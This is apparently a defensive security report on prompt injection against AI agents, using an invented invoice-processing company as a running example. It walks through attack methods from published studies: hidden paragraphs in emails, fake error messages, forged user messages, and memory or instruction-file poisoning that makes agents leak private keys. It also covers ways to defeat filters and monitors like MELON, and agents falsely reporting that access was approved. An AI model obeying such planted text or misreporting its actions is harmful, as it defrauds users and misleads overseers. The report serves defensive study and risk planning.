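| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
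| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. Linking the steps may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Linking the steps made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request will probably be less alert.

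The facts on the approval screen have to come from software that records the agent's actual calls, because an agent that has followed planted text may describe its actions misleadingly. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they took a warning as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

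For a change of bank details, the clerk should see the old and new account numbers, the email containing the new one, and the supplier's phone number from the company's own records. A phone number taken from a fraudulent email would connect the clerk to the attacker. Hossain and colleagues also recommend tying the approval to the exact arguments on the screen, so that the software requires new approval if any of them change before the tool call is sent.

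### Approval fatigue

NIST warns in its August post that relying heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue. It compares this to an attack in which someone who already has the victim's password sends repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks for approval too often similarly trains its user to click "allow", and the approval then no longer shows that the user made a decision.

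Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through a programming session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

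Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with a model that judges each call. The model blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in the comparison, and the testers weren't risking their own files. Even so, human approval seems too weak to be the main defence if it catches only one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

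Many users respond to the prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products also give too little information, showing a raw command on a single line.

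### Approving a plan in advance

Approving a whole plan reduces the number of interruptions. The agent lists its intended steps, the user approves the list, and ordinary code stops any step that isn't on it. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. People also seem to read plans more carefully, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and only 3% of its individual requests, though some of those rejections surely concern the quality of the work and not its safety.

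The user should approve the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, as with CaMeL's programs. The company could approve the six-line invoice program once instead of 200 times a day. If a task's steps depend on what the agent reads, the user has to approve either a vague plan or a series of new ones.

### The approval load under two rules

Suppose the company could require a clerk's approval for every payment or only for changed bank details. Each of the 200 daily invoices leads to one payment, and the 3,000 suppliers make about 300 bank changes a year in total. Reading a payment request might take 33 seconds, roughly the median for the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested. Confirming a bank change by phone might take ten minutes.

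| | Every payment | Changed bank details only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per working day | 200 | 1.2 |
| Requests in a year of 250 working days | 50,000 | 300 |
| Time per working day | 1 hour 50 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time per year | About 460 hours | 50 hours |

Approving every payment takes about nine times as long and would probably protect the company less. Three quarters of the day's requests would arrive after the fiftieth, and by that point Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. Payment clerks may do better, but even a careful clerk could send money to an attacker who has already changed a supplier's bank details, because the next payment request would show a real supplier, a correct amount and the account on file.

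The rule for bank details has a person check each change at a point where a phone call can settle whether it is genuine. The rule doesn't detect false invoices, which the company has to catch by matching invoices against purchase orders. An attacker could also try to wear the team down with false notices, since 50 in a day would require more than eight hours of phone calls. The company should let a clerk reject several notices for one supplier after a single call, and should treat a sudden increase in notices as a sign of attack.

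### Consent screens that an agent can click through

Some approval steps belong to an outside service rather than the company that runs the agent. When an application requests access to someone's account, the service shows a consent screen and waits for the account holder to click a button. The service treats a click from a logged-in browser as the decision of a person who has read the screen. A browser agent working in the same session can also click the button, which sends the service what looks like an ordinary request from the user.

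Hossen tested this assumption in the experiments described earlier, in which a short note on a web page led agents to approve a stranger's access. The agents used browser-use, an open-source toolkit, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, in June 2026. Hossen ran the websites on a local server and gave each party a separate web address. All 73 attacks on unprotected agents succeeded, 53 involving a consent screen and 20 the address for billing events. To reach the consent screen, the agent had to leave the page it was summarising and follow a link to another site. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, the agents sent no such request in any of 92 runs.

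The agents approved the access request on the consent screen, even though the access had the word "privileged" in its name and one version of the screen included an instruction to review the details before approving. The two models differed only when the user had asked for an approval, but for a different account from the one on the screen. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and did not approve it in any of eight runs.

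Telling agents to be careful has also had mixed results on phones. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that answer permission pop-ups while doing tasks in mobile apps. Prompting them to check whether the task needed each permission nearly eliminated the riskier grants, but it also substantially reduced grants in the least risky category.

A service could ask the account holder to confirm an action on a separate device that the agent can't operate. Hossen's test service had no such step, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work. The user might still approve because the agent recommended it. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the protected service refused, the agent's final report advised the user to approve the access. In two others, the report wrongly stated that the access had been approved. The service should therefore tell the user directly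 what was requested and what it decided.

### Records that can explain a tool call

The finance system's access log records the fraudulent change of bank details the same way as a genuine one, because the agent's service account made a permitted change in both cases. To find out why the agent made the change, an investigator needs four more kinds of record.

| Record | What it would contain for the hostile invoice |
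|---|---|
| The request | The task that the company's code gave the agent, and the email that started it |
| The content read | The whole email with its grey paragraph, the supplier's record, and any saved notes in the model's input |
| The tool calls | The lookup, the change of bank details with the old and new numbers, the payment, and the result of each call |
| The policy decisions | Which rule allowed each call, and who approved it after seeing what |

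David C similarly suggests organisations consider logging the model's full input and output, along with its tool use and other system calls. Software outside the agent has to write these records because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong, as Hossen's results show. The records should also include the versions of the model and its instructions, since an investigator may want to repeat the task.

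A complete record shows that the grey paragraph was in the input just before the model proposed the call, but it doesn't prove that the paragraph caused the change. The investigator can test this by running the task on an isolated copy of the system, several times with the paragraph and several times without it. If the agent changes the bank details only when the paragraph is present, the cause is fairly clear.

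### What monitoring can detect

Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal the early attempts. Agents also tend to retry. In Hossen's 70 protected attack runs, the agents sent 103 forbidden requests. A company that counted refusals per task would have noticed many of these runs, but it would miss an attack that works the first time. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents are designed to look for another route when denied permission, so legitimate tasks will produce repeated failures too.

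Alerts based on business activity may be more reliable, since they don't require software to recognise hostile wording. The invented company could raise an alert when two suppliers switch to the same account number, when one email leads to changes for several suppliers, or when a large payment soon follows a change of bank details.

Recognising hostile wording is much harder. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote emails designed to plant false information in an agent's memory and tested whether existing detectors flagged them. A detector that inspects incoming text missed 92% of the emails. Another, which reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions, missed 93% of the attacks on one agent and 40% of those on a second.

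Tracking where data came from works better if the records are complete. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that follows information from file to file and compares the result with the user's instructions. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and 51 when some of the records were missing. When used to block actions before they ran, the monitor reduced harmful results from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on a small open model, and the agent completed 100 ordinary tasks instead of 104.

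### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log of everything the model reads duplicates some of the organisation's most sensitive material. The invoice agent's log would contain names, addresses and the bank details of people who run their own businesses. A personal assistant's log could include medical letters and family arguments. Credentials also end up in logs, and keeping all of this in one place makes the log a target for theft.

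The company can reduce the danger by removing credentials from the logs before saving them and letting only investigators read the full text. Instead of copying each email, it could store a reference and a checksum that would reveal any later change, but this works only if the mailbox keeps the original. The logs contain the attacker's text, which could also mislead a language model used to search them.

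Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but may destroy evidence of an attack. A supplier that sends an invoice every 15 working days might not send its next one until three weeks after the attack. If it waits another 30 days before asking about the missing payment, the company learns of the fraud after 51 days. If the company keeps logs for only 30 days, it will no longer have the hostile email. Ninety days would be a more sensible minimum in this case, with full text for tasks that changed something and less detail for the rest.

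### Why new credentials don't remove the attack

Revoking the stolen tokens ended the attackers' access after the Drift theft. But an agent that gets a new credential after a prompt injection will still read the same mailbox and notes. If the hostile text is still in either, the attack can happen again.

Memory makes this worse because the original email no longer has to be present when the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues sent agents a single email among ordinary ones and counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false information, did not tell the user, and acted on it in a later session. When the agents checked mail on their own, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user's chat window doesn't normally show changes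 to memory.

Asking the agent what it had checked and done made the attack much easier to notice. Full success on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%, but the agent still stored the false information in 67.9% of cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item with its source, asking the user to confirm sensitive additions, and keeping an audit log of changes to memory.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to use outside text to make two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, overwrite their instruction files. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tried it only in early exploration, while Zhang and colleagues optimised their emails for the purpose. The main experiments in *Bad Memory* started with hostile instructions already in the files, which often worked. One told the agent that every new program file should include code that would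 reveal the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 60% of first sessions and in all of the later ones, apparently because the code from the first session made the second request look normal.

A model that recognises an attack may still leave it in place. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed the instruction about the private key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten trials, where a weaker model could later read it. GPT-5.2 moved a different hostile instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace. These results are a good reason not to let the agent clean up its own memory. *Hidden in Memory* adds that a false memory can stay dormant and reappear in several later conversations, so a few normal sessions after an attack don't prove that the memory is clean.

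### A recovery order for the invoice agent

Suppose the attack succeeded while the agent still had permission to change bank details, and a supplier calls seven weeks later about a missing payment. The company should stop the losses first, then save the evidence before anyone deletes anything.

1. **Stop the agent and the money.** Suspend the agent's identity and revoke its tokens. Hold every payment to an account that has changed since the attack could have begun, including payments that staff scheduled, and ask the bank to recall any that have already gone.
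2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the mailbox, the supplier records and any notes or configuration the agent can read.
3. **Find the source.** Search the records for the fraudulent account number, and identify the email and the task that introduced it. Then search for the same number, sender and wording elsewhere, because the attacker may have used several suppliers' names.
4. **Remove the hostile text from everything the agent reads.** Move the emails to a place the agent can't open. Restore its notes and configuration from copies made before it first read them, and check any newer entries by hand.
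5. **Correct the supplier records.** Compare current bank details with a backup from before the attack. At 1.2 changes a working day, seven weeks would include about 42 genuine changes. The accounts team can phone all of those suppliers in about seven hours.
6. **Look for access that outlasts the session.** Remove any unfamiliar application permissions, mail-forwarding rules and addresses for automatic notifications. Replace every credential that was in the model's input or that the agent could have sent to someone.
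7. **Close the path and restart slowly.** Remove the permission to change bank details, then run the hostile invoice through an isolated copy of the agent to confirm that the finance system refuses the change. Give the live agent a new credential and have a clerk approve all its payments for the first few days.

The company should also warn any supplier that received a message from the agent during those seven weeks, because the attacker may have written part of it. If the supplier runs its own agent, the message is also untrusted text in that agent's mailbox.

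## Testing the controls and estimating the remaining risk

Before the company redeploys the repaired invoice agent, it needs a rough estimate of how likely the agent is to fail again. The usual check for a service account is an access review, in which a reviewer lists the account's permissions and removes any that its job doesn't require. This works well for the billing service because its behaviour is fixed.

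Testing whether the invoice agent resists prompt injection requires attacking it. An access review covers only the agent's permissions, so its result would be the same whether the agent ignored every planted instruction or followed them all. The result also wouldn't change if the company switched to a cheaper model that was easier to manipulate. The review is still worth doing, because someone might ask why the agent can change bank details.

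### What a test has to contain

A useful test needs realistic tasks, hostile content where the agent will read it, and measures of both harm and useful work. If the test measured only harm, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

Tests need to check for harm separately from task completion because an attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task perfectly. In an example from *MetaPI* (2026), a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that trains a statistical model. Text planted in the program's documentation leads the agent to copy a system account file. The agent then repairs the program and gets full marks for the task. The testers counted the attack as successful only if the agent ran the copy command, because in some failed attempts it had only written the command in a comment.

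AgentDojo, the source of many results in earlier sections, has all four parts. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Each case works like this:

1. The test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server.
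2. Software inserts the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have written it, for instance in the body of an email.
3. The agent does the task, using tools that read and change the simulated accounts.
4. Ordinary code inspects the accounts afterwards to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that step 4 doesn't use a language model to judge what happened. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete that request, a failed attack isn't evidence that it resists injection.

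AgentDojo's designers described its original attacks as relatively simple, and its tasks don't cover everything a working agent meets. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer test called AgentDyn adds longer jobs and helpful third-party instructions that an agent has to follow to finish its work. Tests should also include false data that contains no instructions, such as an invoice with the wrong bank account for the invoice agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that such data can make web agents click where an attacker chooses and make coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run an attacker's code.

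### Training, filters and attackers who adapt

Developers mostly try to make models resist planted text through training and filters. In training, they show the model many examples of planted text and reward it for ignoring them. A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming content and flags anything resembling an attack. Both methods appeal to companies because neither requires changing the agent's design or permissions.

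Until recently, developers usually tested these defences with a fixed list of known attacks, which can be misleading. In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute reported a test of agent hijacking in which the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the testers' new attacks succeeded in 81%. SecurityWeek reported that in Google's tests of Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks, which are redesigned against the particular defence, had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

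The most thorough demonstration came in October 2025 from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues' attackers worked in a loop, proposing an attack, scoring the result, and using the score to improve the next attempt. They tried four versions:

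- mathematical optimisation using the model's internal workings
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks
- a search in which a language model varied the most promising attacks
- a competition with more than 500 people

The table shows their results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
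| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

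Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful steps as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which helps little when the harmful action looks like part of that request. Against MELON, the attacker added a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising a file, so MELON's second run looked innocent.

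Unlike a stranger emailing invoices, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The human competitors had less information and still succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attacks. They also stress that no experiment can prove a defence robust. It can only show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many defences first described as effective did much worse on more varied data and attacks.

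Filters have particular trouble with attacks that look like ordinary messages. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 8,400 business emails in nearly identical pairs. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to reply. The two filters they tested scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the emails, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. Part of the difficulty is that the email alone can't show whether the recipient gave permission.

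They also compared a Llama model with a version given SecAlign training against prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary model replied to 54% of the emails containing the false claim, and the trained model replied to 88%. The trained model was also more likely to reply to the harmless emails, so the training seems to have made it generally worse at judging what the user had authorised.

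### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Developers often use successful attacks as training material. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH found that a larger collection of these attacks can produce a weaker agent. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes their experiment.

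Researchers used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

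A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which the untrained model was already weak. But they found the same pattern in three of four comparisons. They think the tools partly caused this pattern, because a tool that finds a successful trick keeps rewording it. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn little about the others.

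Other work supports this explanation. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that the variety of jailbreaks written by automated attackers fell by 35% to 40% during training. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on attacks built from only two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow set of strategies when trained against a single defender. Anthropic found a related gap while developing Claude Opus 5.5. After being trained to recognise planted instructions in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted in.

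The Waterloo team's remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. One protected model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

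When a vendor says that its agent has survived training on a million attacks, it is more useful for a company to know how many different techniques the vendor tried and how the agent did against techniques left out of its training.

### Results for recent models

AI developers now publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reported figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, though the figures are for a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

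Damianakis and Psounis also ran their own tests in November 2026. Their program, AutoPI, has a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection. It writes one attack of each kind for the task at hand, then uses another model's feedback to rework those that fail. Most of the attacks that worked were short. One used a fake error message to tell the agent that it couldn't produce a summary and should send a link instead, and the agent sent the attacker's link.

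| Model | Setting | Attack | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
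| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Using tools | Adaptive, 150 attempts | 40% | Damianakis and Psounis |
| GPT-5.4 | Email | The best emails written against another model | 63.3% | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo | Adaptive, up to 601 attempts | 6.2% | Damianakis and Psounis |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo | Attacker trained in advance, 41 attempts | 84.1% | Damianakis and Psounis |

Readers can't use the rows to rank the models, because the attackers and tasks differ. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns of the same problem in research on prompt injection generally. Anyone comparing success rates should also check whether they count attempts or scenarios. If an attack works once in 200 attempts at one scenario, its success rate is 0.5% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

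The setting can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but most attacks succeeded when it used a screen. The type of attack matters too. When Google restricted its attacker to imitating a new turn in the conversation, the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 40% to 64%, which suggests that the unrestricted attacker had underused its best technique.

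The two models in the November tests also differed much more under adaptive attacks than under AgentDojo's standard attack. The standard attack worked in 10.4% of cases on Qwen3.6-35B, a free model that companies can run themselves, and in 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. Adaptive attacks reached a success rate of 84.1% on Qwen but never exceeded 6.2%, or 6 of 97 scenarios, on Haiku. The adaptive attackers used mid-sized or smaller open models to write their attacks, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

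Controls outside the model made the weaker model, Qwen, considerably safer. Damianakis and Psounis added Progent, which derives a policy from the user's request, and replayed 351 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen. Only 7.7% still worked. Two similar systems allowed 2.6% and 8.3%. The three systems reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks weren't adapted to these systems, so an attacker who knew about the policy would probably do better.

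Models seem to be improving. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, March 2026) describes a public Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Anthropic later reported, in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. A low attack success rate is worth paying for, but the company deploying the agent can't treat it as zero.

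### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Some researchers doubt that better models can ever eliminate prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, including who asked for it and on what authority. An attacker can supply a false context in which a harmful action would be appropriate. If the agent rejects all claims about context that would justify such an action, it will also reject the true ones.

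Their proof concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same information and the action is harmful. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on that information. Since it can't distinguish the situations, p is the same in both, so:

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of refusing the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1

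Suppose a supplier and a fraudster send word-for-word identical notices of a new bank account. If the agent accepts 90% of such notices, it accepts 90% of the frauds and refuses 10% of the honest changes. Whatever share it accepts, the two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. Making the model more suspicious reduces the frauds it accepts but increases the honest changes it refuses, and a more intelligent model has the same problem.

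The proof assumes that the agent has to decide without further information that would separate the two cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't show such pairs exist in every deployment, and that a trustworthy check removes the problem for the pair it distinguishes. For example, the accounts team can tell the honest notice from the fraudulent one by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain independence. This seems plausible for a general assistant that has to judge all kinds of claims, but the invoice agent depends on only a few claims, and the company can check them.

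Their main experiment tested an email assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without a check. The assistant's tasks didn't authorise it to send anything, and an attacking model rewrote its own emails after each failure. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases, and the rewritten ones in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Usually the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it below the text of its own email. The setup favoured the attacker, because the assistant's instructions told it to send appropriate replies without asking first, and the attacker had read those instructions. A search of the user's sent mail would probably have exposed most of the forgeries.

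Clearer instructions reduced unauthorised messages in another test, which involved no attacker. A colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to write to an outsider, that the user hadn't. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. An honest invoice that asks for payment and also mentions a new bank account contains a similar mixture, so the company should include such invoices in its tests.

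### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
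|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The formula can overstate the danger because real attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks and models resist an attack however often the attacker repeats it, while others fail on the first attempt. With a 17.8% success rate per attempt, independent attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached a cumulative success rate of 78.6% after about eight attempts, but the actual attacks took 200. The difference is more extreme for Claude Haiku 5.5, where the standard attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios on the first attempt and hundreds of further attempts never brought any attacker's total above 6.

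The formula can also badly understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker could send up to 45 emails per scenario and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. At the original rate of 0.67%, 45 independent emails would have succeeded in only about 26%. Learning explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first rewritten email already worked in 61.4% of cases. A rate measured with one set of emails was almost useless for predicting how often a more skilful attacker could succeed.

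Attackers can also practise on other systems. The best attack emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked, unchanged, on 92.6% of attempts against Gemini 3 Pro. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* examined 1,433 winning attacks from a competition and found the same techniques used across different industries. A fake approval from a vice-president that worked on an expenses agent had much the same form as an attack that multiplied an industrial order by 50. An attacker may therefore have made hundreds of attempts against a private copy of the same model before a company receives its first hostile invoice.

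Repeated attempts also help defenders, because each failure may raise an alarm. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious invoices, the number of attempts, n, stays small unless the attacker keeps changing addresses.

### Whether to deploy the invoice agent

Suppose the company tests its original agent, which can change bank details, with 300 varied hostile invoices, and three succeed, a rate of 1%. If attackers send 100 hostile invoices a year, the company should expect one fraud a year on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

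Each fraud could divert four payments, which would cost £80,000 at the payment limit or £6,000 for average invoices of £1,500. If attempts do not succeed or fail independently, many losses could occur together. For example, if the 1% comes from a single wording that always works, an attacker who discovers it could use it in the names of 100 suppliers and take up to £8 million.

The alternative is an agent that follows the company's policy, in which ordinary code refuses any change of bank details and passes the notice to the accounts team. For this agent, the company can assume that every hostile invoice fools the model. To test the policy on that assumption, it replaces the model with a short script that proposes the worst calls it can think of:

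- a change of bank details
- a payment to an account that isn't on file
- a payment for more than the order, or a second payment for the same order
- a payment that takes the day's total above £400,000
- an email to a stranger, or one containing other suppliers' details

The code should refuse every harmful call in the test. It should then accept a batch of legitimate invoices, to confirm that the controls don't block valid payments. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive future attackers are, but the test can still miss a harmful call that nobody thought to include.

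Suppose all of this works, and the phone check fails for one fraudulent notice in 1,000.

| | Original agent | Agent under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile invoices a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share that fool the model | 1%, measured | 100%, assumed |
| Share of those that lead to a fraudulent bank change | 100% | 0.1% |
| Expected frauds a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss a year | £6,000 to £80,000 | £600 to £8,000 |
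| Staff time checking bank changes | None | 67 hours |

The 67 hours cover 300 genuine notices and 100 fraudulent ones at ten minutes each. At £30 an hour they cost £2,000, which is less than the reduction in expected losses even if the diverted invoices are of average size. The company should deploy the agent under the policy, not the original one. Most of the remaining risk is that a false notice deceives a clerk, which could already happen before the company had an agent.

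A better model could in theory reverse this decision. For average invoices, attacks on the original agent would have to succeed less than about 0.33% of the time for the expected loss to fall below the £2,000 that the checks cost. For payments at the limit, the rate would have to be below 0.025%. If n independent attacks all fail in testing, the company can rule out success rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. It would therefore need about 900 failed attacks in a row for average invoices and 12,000 for payments at the limit. Even then, it would have measured the model's resistance only to the kinds of attack it tried.

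Testing the model still helps the company choose between models and estimate how many false notices will reach the accounts team. The company should repeat both tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and include people among the attackers. If the script gets a forbidden payment through, the agent should stop paying invoices until someone fixes the code, even if the model scored well.
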